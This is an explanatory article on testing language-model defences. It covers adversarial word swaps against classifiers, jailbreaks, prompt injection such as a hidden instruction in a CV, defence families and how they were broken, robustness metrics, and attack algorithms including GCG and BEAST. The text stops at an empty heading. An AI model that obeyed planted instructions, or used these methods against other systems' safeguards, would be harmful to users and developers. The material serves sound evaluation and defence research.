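# Adversarial robustness of language models: testing defences with iterative attacks and weighing robustness against benign accuracy

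## Attacks, defences and why one score is not enough

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep working correctly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Language models are programs that take in text and either label it (as spam or not spam, for example) or write text in reply. All of them make some mistakes on ordinary text, and testing a model on a sample of such text shows roughly how often. Attackers, however, search for inputs that the model gets wrong, so a model that is right nine times in ten on ordinary text can be wrong almost every time on text an attacker has chosen.

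Developers respond with defences, such as extra instructions, extra training and filters, meant to keep the model behaving as intended. The defended model is the whole system with those defences switched on. A defence's value depends on how well the defended model withstands an attacker who keeps trying and how well it still serves everyone else. A defence that does perfectly on one of these can still be worthless if it fails on the other.

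### A film review, reworded

A sentiment classifier labels a piece of text, often a film review, as positive or negative. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, gave one the sentence "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." They then changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". The new sentence is still clearly negative, yet the classifier gave the two versions opposite labels. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example.

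A program called TextFooler found the rewording using only the classifier's answers and confidence scores. It ranks the words by influence, deleting each in turn and measuring how much the score for the correct label changes. It then replaces words with synonyms, starting with the most influential word, until the label changes. It rejects synonyms that are the wrong part of speech or that change the sentence's meaning too much, as measured by a second model. On IMDB film reviews, TextFooler cut the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing about 6% of the words.

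Most of that damage comes from the search. On a set of shorter reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 68.3% when randomly chosen words were replaced, and to 11.5% when the same share of words was chosen by influence. Human judges' labels for original and altered short reviews agreed 92% of the time, so the alterations mostly kept their meaning for people. A few may still have changed the sentiment, and those should not count against the model.

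Later attacks can succeed by changing very few words. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), BERT misclassified a news item after an attack replaced "Congress" with "Senate" and "final" with "ultimate", which hardly changes what the story is about. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), most of the successful attacks on misinformation classifiers replaced a single word.

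The IMDB result includes the three quantities that any test of a defence has to account for. Benign accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the model handles correctly, which for BERT was 90.9%. Robust accuracy is the share it still handles correctly under the worst attack that the test's rules allow. The 13.6% is an upper estimate of this, since a better search could only lower it. Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. TextFooler flipped about 85% of the reviews that BERT had labelled correctly before the attack.

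### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A chat model doesn't output a single label that an attacker could change, so attacks target its behaviour. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Common approaches include rewording the request or presenting it as part of a story.

In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who plants instructions in material that the model will read while working for someone else. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve it for interview. If the model follows that instruction, it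 has treated the candidate's data as a command from the recruiter. Ordinary databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by making the database engine keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation. It receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so David C doubts that anyone will ever fix this weakness completely.

Attacks can do more harm when the model is an agent, meaning that it can use tools to search the web, send mail or run code. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) lists stealing private data, running untrusted code and deleting a directory among the goals of such attacks. The paper also uses "prompt injection" more broadly, to include a user's attempts to override the developer's instructions directly in the chat. Planted, or indirect, injections differ because they harm a user who has done nothing wrong.

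Free-form output also makes scoring harder. The label a model gives a film review is either right or wrong, but a person or program has to judge whether a chat model's reply was actually harmful, and that judgement can be mistaken.

### Four families of defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined twelve published defences and sorted them into four families.

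The simplest defences add text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted material and tells the model to treat it as data, not as instructions. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, so the model reads the request last.

Training on attacks changes the model itself. Developers collect or generate attack texts, pair them with the behaviour they want, and train the model further on these pairs. They hope the model will learn to resist attacks in general, not only the ones it was trained on.

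Filters leave the model unchanged and add a separate detector before or after it. The detector is usually a small classifier trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. When it flags a text, the system blocks that text and returns a stock refusal. A filter is easy to add to an existing product, but it is also a text classifier, so it has the weaknesses seen in the film review examples.

Hidden checks rely on something the attacker presumably does not know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably diverted it, and the system rejects the text. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a bland request to summarise. If the agent takes the same actions both times, the user's request cannot have caused them, and an instruction in the material the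 agent read probably did.

Each idea is plausible, and the reported attack success rates for most of the twelve defences were near zero. Nasr and colleagues designed attacks specifically to break these defences and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

### Two useless defences

If a developer defends a chat model by making it refuse every request, its attack success rate is zero against any attacker. No jailbreak will get a harmful answer out of it, and no planted instruction will make it send a file. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call such a model "safe-but-useless" in *Position*. The model even scores 100% on robust accuracy in a jailbreak test, because it ought to refuse every request in the test. The problem shows up only on ordinary requests, where its benign accuracy is zero.

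The equivalent among classifiers is a sentiment model that answers "positive" to everything. Rewording a review never changes its answer, so on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad reviews it gets the same half right before and after the attack. A report that gave only the attack success rate, or only the drop in accuracy, would make this model look like the best defence available.

Now suppose the developer installs a defence that passes every input through unchanged. It never blocks a legitimate user and loses no benign accuracy. BERT with this defence still labels 90.9% of ordinary IMDB reviews correctly, and TextFooler still reduces its accuracy to 13.6%.

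Real defences lie somewhere between these two and can move towards either. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the injections that got past the filters often looked like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have flagged many harmless texts. Similarly, a model rewarded in training only for resisting attacks could earn the maximum reward by refusing to do anything, so Wallace and colleagues also reward their defender models for finishing the user's task.

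How much benign accuracy is worth giving up for robustness depends on how the model is used. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of recommendations for testing defences, notes that where attacks are very rare and a successful one does little damage, any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs may be too much. A larger loss may be acceptable for a mail assistant with access to a company's files, because a successful attack could do more damage. Deciding in either case requires measuring benign accuracy and accuracy under attack on the same defended model.

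Benign accuracy and accuracy under attack can also rank systems differently. *Semantics as a Shield* (2025) studies prompt injection against language models doing sentiment classification. On clean inputs, mistral-small scored 91.0% and mistral-large 90.5%. With an attack text attached, mistral-small scored 81.5% and mistral-large 82.0%. These half-point differences are too small to choose a model on. The drop of about nine points in both models is more useful, and it is a minimum, since an attacker who kept revising the attached text might do better.

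### From pictures to text

Research on adversarial attacks predates chat models. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), researchers showed in 2004 that altered messages could defeat the spam filters of the time, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks with altered inputs. Neural networks are the kind of model behind modern image recognition and language models. Most work over the following years concerned images.

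An image is a grid of numbers, which makes the attacker's search straightforward. Anyone with access to the network can compute its gradient, which shows which way to change each pixel to increase the model's error the most. The attack changes the pixels slightly in that direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats, perhaps thousands of times. Every pixel must stay within a fixed distance of its original value, commonly 8 parts in 255. The picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier gives it a different label.

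Many defences against this appeared, and attackers often broke them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on disrupting the gradient, which hid the model's errors from the standard attack without removing them. Using attacks that worked around the disrupted gradient, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the limits on the attacker specified for each defence. Two years later Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen more. The papers proposing these defences had already tested them with attacks tailored to each one, but not thoroughly enough. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the team concluded that this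 kind of testing cannot be automated.

Some published robustness scores were much too high. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) ran a standard set of attacks against many image defences. One defence's robust accuracy fell from the reported 66.9% to 26.9%, while another's fell only from 62.5% to 59.5%. The first defence also had higher benign accuracy (92.8% against 89.7%), so in the published figures it looked better than the second on both measures.

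The image researchers' method is hard to apply to text because words are discrete. No word lies a hundredth of the way from "films" to "movies", so the gradient points towards changes that an attacker cannot write. There are also too many possible changes to try one by one. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed only swaps between similar words, such as "made" for "delivered", and still counted a median of 10<sup>31</sup> permitted versions per film review. A normally trained classifier was only 8% accurate against swaps chosen from that set.

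Text also has no natural measure of how small a change is. Jin and colleagues give an example in which replacing one ordinary word changes the correct answer in a test of whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat, but "a girl is running" does not. NIST describes the reverse case, in which almost every character of a word changes but the meaning stays the same. A chatbot refused a request containing a forbidden word but complied when the word was drawn as a picture in keyboard characters.

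For jailbreaks, researchers mostly let the attacker write anything. Rando and colleagues explain that a limit made sense for images because the right label depends on the picture, so replacing a cat with a dog is no attack, but a dangerous answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt. It is hard to define which outputs a model must never produce, and harder to test that it never produces them, because a user can break a harmful request into questions that each look innocent. This complicates the view of some researchers that defence should be easier for jailbreaks because the model only has to avoid certain outputs.

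People are good at attacking language models, which they never were with image classifiers. On a subset of the defences and scenarios that Nasr and colleagues tested, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a human competition collectively succeeded every time. That advantage may already be shrinking. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI trained against a varied group of defending models, found more working prompt injections than human attackers had on scenarios from a 2025 competition. The comparison covers one set of scenarios, but on this evidence an automated attacker is a much more serious test than it was a year earlier.

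## Stating the claim a defence makes

A claim about a defence is testable only if it comes with a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker is allowed to change. Without one, the claim that a model "resists jailbreaks" cannot be tested, because the developer can dismiss any successful jailbreak as more than a real attacker would attempt, and a critic can say that testers who found none gave up too soon. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a defence proposed without a threat model is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

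A company's rules for users are a reasonable starting point for the claim. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* turns a rule against using the model for malicious cyberattacks into a requirement that safeguards prevent this use. A user who carries out such an attack is at fault for breaking the rule, but the attack also means that the safeguards failed. The institute asks developers to state which attackers they have in mind and what assumptions they make.

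The threat model also limits which attacks can refute the claim. If a developer claims that a classifier withstands synonym swaps, an attack that inserts a new sentence does not refute the claim, although it may show that the claim has little practical value.

### Robust accuracy as a formula

Written as a formula, robust accuracy is an average in which an input counts as correct only if the model gets it right whatever the attacker does to it:

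robust accuracy = E<sub>(x, y) ~ D</sub> [ min<sub>x′ ∈ A(x)</sub> 1{f(x′) = y} ]

The pair (x, y) is a test input and its correct label, such as a film review and "negative". D is the population of inputs that the test set represents, and E is the average over that population, which testers estimate from the test set. A(x) is the allowed set, meaning every input the attacker may submit in place of x, including x itself. The defended model is f, and f(x′) is its answer to an input x′ in A(x). The expression 1{f(x′) = y} equals 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and "min" is the lowest value of that expression over all x′ in A(x).

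A review with a thousand permitted versions therefore scores 0 if the model mislabels any of them. Since A(x) includes x, robust accuracy cannot exceed benign accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of the formula to train models, replacing right or wrong with a loss, a number that grows as the model's error gets worse. The attacker looks for the input in the allowed set that gives the largest loss.

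Testers can estimate an average from a few hundred samples, but a worst case is much harder to find. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an attacker searching for one might find it quickly. Unless testers can check all of A(x), or prove something about it, they can only report an upper estimate of worst-case accuracy, like the 13.6% for BERT under TextFooler.

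### What the attacker may change

For word substitutions, Jia and colleagues give each position in the text a list of permitted words, which includes the original word. A(x) is the set of all texts formed by taking one word from each list. A four-word sentence with three permitted words at each position has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 versions. *SAFER* (2020) also limits how many words the attacker may change. With a limit of one, the same sentence has nine versions: the original and two alternatives at each of the four positions.

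The lists are supposed to preserve the text's meaning. Jia and colleagues start from each word's eight nearest neighbours in a numerical map of word meanings that keeps opposites apart, and drop any that make the sentence much less natural. An earlier attack had recomputed the lists after every swap, so one word could change repeatedly and drift away from its original meaning. When Jia and colleagues linked words to their neighbours, then to their neighbours' neighbours and so on, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in one group that included "good" and "terrible". To limit drift, they compute the lists from the original sentence and allow one swap per word.

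In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared defences under a different set of limits on the attacker. The altered text had to score at least 0.84 out of 1 for similarity to the original. The attacker could choose from at most 50 synonyms for each word, and could change at most 10% of the words in a film review or 30% in a shorter news item. One reason they gave for the percentage limit was that defences perform too badly without it. The limit is reasonable in a benchmark meant to compare defences, but a real attacker has no reason to keep to it.

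A real attacker's main constraint is their own purpose. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes someone who illegally streams a boxing match and needs to evade software that detects copied video. The picture has to remain watchable, but the streamer can crop it heavily or film it off a television, because the viewers want the stream to get through. Similarly, someone disguising malware can make any change that leaves the program working.

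For a jailbreak, x is a harmful goal, such as obtaining instructions for a particular weapon, and A(x) is every prompt that the system accepts, in any language or encoding, because there is no original text to preserve. A claim about jailbreaks should therefore specify whether the attacker can send several messages in one conversation, or attach images and files. A defence that withstands any single message may still fail over a longer conversation.

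Prompt injection falls in between, since the attacker controls only part of the input. Suppose the input consists of a trusted part u, containing the developer's instructions and the user's request, and a data part d, such as a web page. A(x) then contains every input in which u is unchanged and d includes a span of text that the attacker wrote. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, a model trained to resist injections, they let the attacker add text only at the start of the data. A claim should specify the span's position and maximum length, and whether the attacker knows u when writing it. Someone who plants text on a public web page usually doesn't know what users will ask, so a single text has to work for many requests. This is harder than writing a new text for each request, so a defence that survives it may still fail against text written for a specific request.

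### What the attacker sees and knows

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and can compute gradients. At the next level, the attacker can send inputs and see the model's scores for each possible label or word. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final label or text, as an ordinary chatbot user does. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a "no-box" level, where the attacker cannot query the model.

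An attacker who sees only output text may still have read the paper that describes the defence, and this knowledge can make attacks considerably more successful. Against MELON, the defence that runs an agent twice and compares its actions, an automated search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence. With full information, the search soon found a conditional instruction that told the model to behave innocently if it was only summarising, and success rose to 95%.

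Gilmer and colleagues explain that defence is easier when attackers settle on a method before the defender builds anything, because the defender can collect examples of their texts and train a detector on them. If the defender goes first, attackers can write texts to evade the detector, and the defender has no fixed collection of attacks to learn from. A test with old attack texts covers only the easier case, where the attackers move first.

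In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) state unusually clearly which attacker they tested their defence against. AlcaTRAz defends against jailbreaks by inserting punctuation at chosen points in a user's prompt before the model reads it. The idea is that this disrupts jailbreaks, which often depend on precise wording or structure, but leaves ordinary questions understandable. An evolutionary search determined which characters to insert and where, by generating many candidate rules and keeping those that best suppressed harmful answers.

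Reš and colleagues describe three attackers. The first is unaware of the defence, the second knows that some defence of this kind is present, and the third knows the exact rule and can revise attacks against the defended model. They used fixed attack texts, so they tested only the first attacker. They describe the third as a worst case and claim no robustness against it.

The evaluation of AlcaTRAz used 22 known attacks on 33 open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) and compared the defence with three others. Llama Guard is a classifier that blocks content it labels unsafe, RA-LLM randomly drops parts of the prompt, and Goal Prioritization instructs the model to put safety before helpfulness. A judge model scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 10 by how fully they complied, and replies to ordinary questions by how well they answered.

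| Defence | Mean score, harmful requests (lower is safer) | Harmful requests scoring 8–10 | Mean score, ordinary questions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.65 | 49.8% | 8.62 |
| Llama Guard | 1.30 | 6.0% | 1.10 |
| RA-LLM | 5.52 | 52.7% | 8.28 |
| Goal Prioritization | 5.98 | 54.8% | 5.70 |
| AlcaTRAz | 4.48 | 26.9% | 8.35 |

These results support a fairly narrow claim: when users send known jailbreaks without adapting them to AlcaTRAz, the share of severely harmful replies falls by nearly half, with little loss on short factual questions. Coding, long documents and multi-turn conversations remain untested. The results also suggest that AlcaTRAz may do worse against stronger attackers. One of the attacks it handled worst was a random search that optimises its text, which still had a median score of 8 with the defence on. An attacker who knew the rule could run such a search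 directly against the defended model.

### Why a secret design does not count

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The best known is that a cipher must stay secure even if an enemy steals its design. Only the key has to stay secret, and the users can change it.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* applies the principle to machine learning, even where attackers cannot see the model's weights. Designs become known through published papers, leaked code and former employees, and attackers can also learn a lot by sending inputs and studying the replies. If a defence works only while its design is secret, a successful test shows that the design was still secret that day, but not how long it will stay secret. Once the design is known, the developer needs a new defence.

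A defence may rely on a secret if the secret is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, provided the defence assumes that the attacker knows how the system draws them. A fixed random vector added to the model's output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

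AlcaTRAz's rule would be a poor secret by this standard. The search that found it ran for 105 generations, each testing 50 candidate rules on 230 prompts. That required about 1.2 million model replies, and the judge model had to score each one. Replacing a leaked rule by the same method would take about as much computation again. A user might also recover parts of the rule by asking the model to repeat a message exactly, since the model receives the message with the punctuation already inserted.

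Athalye and colleagues suggest that any convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training algorithm and send it queries. The defender may still withhold the weights, the training data and the values of any random numbers. White-box testing is stricter, and a defence that really withstands an attacker with full access also withstands one with less, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

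### The case for testing weaker attackers too

Worst-case testing can seem remote from the attacks systems actually face. Many attackers copy prompts from the internet and move on if they fail, so a defence that stops them prevents real harm even if an expert could beat it. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tested but still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Developers who judged defences only by the worst case might discard protection that is easy to add, or accept a large loss of benign accuracy to stop attackers they never face.

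This argument is strongest where outsiders have very little access. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concerns software that looks for intrusions in network traffic. Outsiders cannot normally query such software, let alone compute its gradients, and the paper cites earlier research that found no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients to evade detection. It concludes that resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit in this field.

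Weak attacks can also rule out bad defences with little effort. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tests jailbreak defences with publicly available prompts, sent by an attacker who doesn't know which defence is in place. A developer whose defence fails this test can't argue that the attacker was unrealistically strong.

For language models, though, the gap between weak and strong attackers is narrower than it looks. Anyone can query a public chatbot, so the intrusion-detection argument applies only in part. Attackers without gradients can also run a cruder search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that they would try random changes and keep the best, much as a gradient attack does. And once an expert finds a working jailbreak, anyone can copy the text. A good result against unaware attackers is therefore worth reporting as an estimate of protection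 against today's routine attacks, but it does not replace a test against an attacker who knows the defence.

A developer can report results for attackers with different levels of access, as *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) does for a prompt-injection defence. One attacker had inside knowledge and a reconstructed copy of part of the defence, while another saw only the model's output. The second attacker could not tell from an ordinary-looking answer whether an injection had worked, so the testers gave it a judge model to help. The defence held in 87% of cases against each attacker, but with only 30 scenarios per attacker, the uncertainty range was 70% to 95%. The test could easily have missed a real difference in how well the defence held against each one.

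### Converting attack success rate to robust accuracy

Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test inputs correctly before any attack, and an attacker then flips 190 of those 950. Benign accuracy is 95%. The attack success rate is 190/950, or 20%, because the attacker gets no credit for inputs that the model already got wrong. Robust accuracy is 760/1,000, or 76%, because the 190 flipped inputs and the 50 original mistakes both count against the model. The general conversion is:

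robust accuracy = benign accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

In the example, accuracy under attack is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. A report that divided the 190 flips by all 1,000 inputs would give an attack success rate of 19%, and one that counted every wrong answer under attack would give 24%. Each figure describes the same test, so a report has to state what it counted and what it divided by.

The conversion can show which denominator a paper used. For an undefended BERT attacked with TextFooler, Li and colleagues report 94.5% benign accuracy, 19.1% accuracy under attack and an attack success rate of 79.6%. Dividing the lost 75.4 points by 94.5 gives 79.8%, which is close enough to the reported 79.6% to show that they excluded texts BERT had already misclassified. The 0.2-point difference could be because they measured benign accuracy on a larger set of texts than they attacked.

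Two models with the same attack success rate can also differ in robust accuracy. If a second classifier has 80% benign accuracy and the same 20% attack success rate as the first, its robust accuracy is 64%, compared with 76% for the first.

### When there is no correct label

In a jailbreak test, the verdict of a judge (a person, a program or another model) replaces the correct label. The formula stays the same. A goal scores 1 if no prompt in the allowed set produces a reply that the judge counts as a success for the attacker, and 0 otherwise. Prompt injections can be easier to score. StruQ's test checks whether the model prints a fixed phrase, and testers can check whether an agent sent the email or deleted the file. They should separately check whether the agent finished the user's task.

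The definition of a successful attack can greatly change the measured success rate. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, could not always reproduce published attack success rates. One reason is that some researchers count any reply that isn't an explicit refusal as a success, others require a real attempt to answer, and others require a reply that fulfils the harmful goal. Older attacks may also work less well on newer models.

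The benchmark comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and scores each reply on two scales from 0 to 2. "Legitimization" measures whether the reply treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and "enablement" measures whether it gives practical help. A reply that condemns bomb-making and then explains how to make a bomb scores 0 for legitimization and 2 for enablement. In nine of the eleven harm categories, a 2 on either scale makes the reply a violation. For privacy and sexual content, only enablement counts. If the model replies in code or a cipher, the evaluator tries to decode the reply and scores its meaning.

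Maple and colleagues separated baseline safety from robustness by sending each of 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then rewritten using known jailbreak techniques. Plain requests produced violations 11.08% of the time and rewritten ones 18.65%. The difference of 7.57 percentage points is the "Resilience Gap". Without the plain requests, a reader couldn't tell how much of the 18.65% was due to the attacks, since the models would have answered many of those requests anyway. These rates are approximate because the automated judge made many mistakes.

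Some of the categories with the lowest violation rates at baseline changed most under attack. The rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons. The rate for sexual content fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Three of the larger models also produced fewer violations under attack than without it, perhaps because they recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the rewritten requests.

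Such a fall would be impossible under the worst-case formula, since an attacker can always send the plain request. It appears here because the benchmark averages over its attacks instead of taking the most successful one for each request. An attacker who used only role-play and template jailbreaks would have produced violations 35.7% of the time, nearly twice the overall average. The attacker in this benchmark also sends only one message and never revises it. The Resilience Gap therefore measures how much known jailbreaks weaken a model on average, and a determined attacker could succeed considerably more often.

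An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. *SoK* (2025) used the same black-box attacks on models with accessible weights and models available only as black boxes. The attack success rate was 36.8% for the first group and 26.5% for the second, yet attacks produced newly harmful answers at almost the same rate, 21.2% and 20.4%. Attacks backfired much more often on the first group, in 20.3% of cases compared with 4.2%, meaning that the model would have answered harmfully without the attack but didn't with it. A paired test can measure both kinds of change, and only the newly harmful answers are evidence that the attack broke through a safeguard.

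## Running an iterative attack on the defended model

Most iterative attacks repeat four steps, which Nasr and colleagues call propose, score, select and update. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, sends them to the defended model and scores each result by how close it came to the goal. The attacker selects the best candidates and uses them to update whatever produces the next batch, which could be a pool of texts, an attacking model or a human tester's idea of what might work. The loop ends when a candidate succeeds or the attack budget runs out.

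An attack is iterative only if later attempts use the results of earlier ones. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that randomly picks one of eight known disguises for each attempt and applies it to the original request. A failed attempt has no effect on the next one, so this is a static attack with retries.

### A review attacked by hand

In an invented example, a classifier gives the review "A delightful film with superb acting and a moving finale" a positive score of 0.96. It labels a review negative if the score falls below 0.50. The threat model allows three substitutes for each of the six main words and at most one swap per word, which makes 4<sup>6</sup> = 4,096 permitted versions, including the original. The attacker sees only the scores.

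| Queries | What the attacker sends | Positive score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original review | 0.96 | |
| 2–7 | The review with one main word deleted | "superb" 0.70, "delightful" 0.81, "moving" 0.88, "acting" 0.94, "film" 0.95, "finale" 0.95 | Start with "superb", then "delightful", then "moving" |
| 8–10 | "superb" replaced | "excellent" 0.95, "terrific" 0.90, "formidable" 0.74 | Keep "formidable" |
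| 11–13 | "delightful" replaced as well | "lovely" 0.71, "charming" 0.68, "disarming" 0.55 | Keep "disarming" |
| 14–16 | "moving" replaced as well | "poignant" 0.57, "touching" 0.52, "stirring" 0.41 | The label flips |

After 16 queries, the review reads "A disarming film with formidable acting and a stirring finale." A person would still call it positive, but the classifier now labels it negative. The attack worked because the attacker could see the score fall before the label changed. If the classifier had returned only its label, it would have returned "positive" for each of the first 15 queries, and the attacker would have had no reason to prefer "formidable" to "excellent".

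TextFooler, the attack on BERT described earlier, works in much the same way. If several substitutes flip the label, it uses the one that keeps the sentence closest in meaning to the original. Jin and colleagues report that it needed an average of 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words and 1,134 for reviews of about 215 words.

### Better searches over word swaps

Ranking the words first saves queries, but the ranking comes from the original text and may be out of date after a swap or two. Plain greedy search skips the ranking, tries every permitted swap at every position, keeps the best one, and repeats with the remaining swaps. In the example, three rounds would take 18, 15 and 12 queries, for a total of 46 including the query on the original text. The number of queries grows roughly with the square of the text's length, while with ranking it grows in proportion to the length.

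Greedy search can also miss the best combination of swaps, because that combination may not include the best first swap. Beam search therefore carries several texts forward from each round. With two texts, the example would take up to 73 queries. Particle swarm optimisation keeps a population of texts, changes them at random, and mixes each one with its own best earlier version and the best version found across the population.

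Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, compared these algorithms while holding the permitted swaps fixed. Beam search and particle swarm optimisation succeeded most often. They recommend one of these two unless the texts are long or time is short, in which case greedy search with ranking does well enough. The permitted swaps mattered more than the algorithm. Against BERT on Yelp reviews, greedy search with ranking succeeded 33.7% of the time with one set of permitted swaps and 91.9% with another. With the first set, no algorithm did better than 47.2%. A tester who wants to show that a new search is stronger therefore has to keep the permitted swaps the same.

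A weak search can make a defence look less useful than it is. In *Less is More*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) attacked BERT on IMDB reviews with TextFooler and with a local search, which picks the most damaging change at each step and needs more queries. Ordinary BERT was 36.2% accurate under TextFooler and 3.5% under local search. A BERT model trained to resist word swaps was 65.0% accurate under TextFooler and 58.5% under local search. The training therefore appeared to add about 29 points under the weaker attack and 55 under the stronger one.

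Lu and colleagues also studied why such swaps work and found that, in around 90% of successful examples from six attacks, the altered text used words or short word sequences that were rarer in the classifier's training data than the originals. Classifiers are trained on fewer examples of rare wording, though people can usually read it without trouble.

### Searching for a suffix with gradients

To jailbreak a chat model, an attacker can leave the request as it is and search for text to add at the end. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It searches for a suffix of 20 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. Its aim is to make the model begin its reply by agreeing to the request, on the theory that a model which has begun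 to comply will usually go on. The attack minimises this loss:

L(s) = −log p(t | x, s)

Here x is the request, s is the suffix, t is the agreeing opening the attacker wants, and p is the probability that the model produces t given x and s. The loss falls as p rises.

At each step, the attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the token at each of the suffix's 20 positions. It uses these gradients to estimate how much the loss would change if each token in the vocabulary were placed at each position. The 256 tokens with the lowest estimated loss at each position form a shortlist of 5,120 possible changes. The attack draws 512 changes at random from the shortlist, runs the model on each resulting suffix to get its exact loss, and keeps the suffix with the lowest loss. Over 500 steps, it makes 256,000 of these exact checks.

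The exact checks are necessary because tokens are discrete. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) reports that the gradient is far from an accurate estimate of the new loss. The gradient doesn't need to be accurate, since it only has to get enough good tokens onto the shortlist. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one that takes less compute, and leaves the exact checks unchanged.

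Drawing changes from all 20 positions also helps. An older method, AutoPrompt, chooses one position in advance and tests replacements only there. Zou and colleagues ran GCG and AutoPrompt with the same number of checks per step. GCG got the open-weight model Vicuna-7B to output an exact harmful string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

GCG edits tokens, but a real attacker submits text, which the system may split into different tokens. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) explains that GCG normally discards any suffix whose tokens change when it is converted to text and back. Without this check, a tester could report a successful attack that nobody could reproduce by typing the suffix.

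GCG works on classifiers too. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used the wrong label as the target instead of an agreeing opening, and searched for a 10-token suffix for each text. They attacked only texts that the model had classified correctly. They also ran an attack that tried fresh random tokens each time, to show how much of GCG's success comes from its search rather than from adding any nonsense at all.

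Nasr and colleagues think gradient attacks on language models are still unreliable and generally recommend searching over text directly. They used GCG against only one of the twelve defences they tested. Work on GCG continues, though. *Claudini* (2026) describes an AI agent that designs, programs and tests new GCG-style algorithms by itself.

### Building a readable suffix

GCG's suffixes usually look like gibberish, so a simple filter can catch them by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. BEAST, an attack from *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024), avoids this detection by drawing every token from the target model's next-token predictions.

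BEAST builds the suffix from left to right with a beam search. For example, it might start a step with seven partial suffixes, sample seven possible next tokens for each, score the 49 resulting candidates and keep the seven with the lowest loss. It repeats this until the suffix is long enough. Keeping and sampling fewer candidates makes the attack faster but less likely to succeed. BEAST needs no gradients, but it needs the model's token probabilities to sample and score candidates.

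Howe and colleagues used BEAST to attack classifiers. Because a classifier doesn't predict next words, they drew the attack's tokens from a small separate language model. On a random sample of texts, the attack got past a perplexity filter they had built.

### Using a model to write the attack

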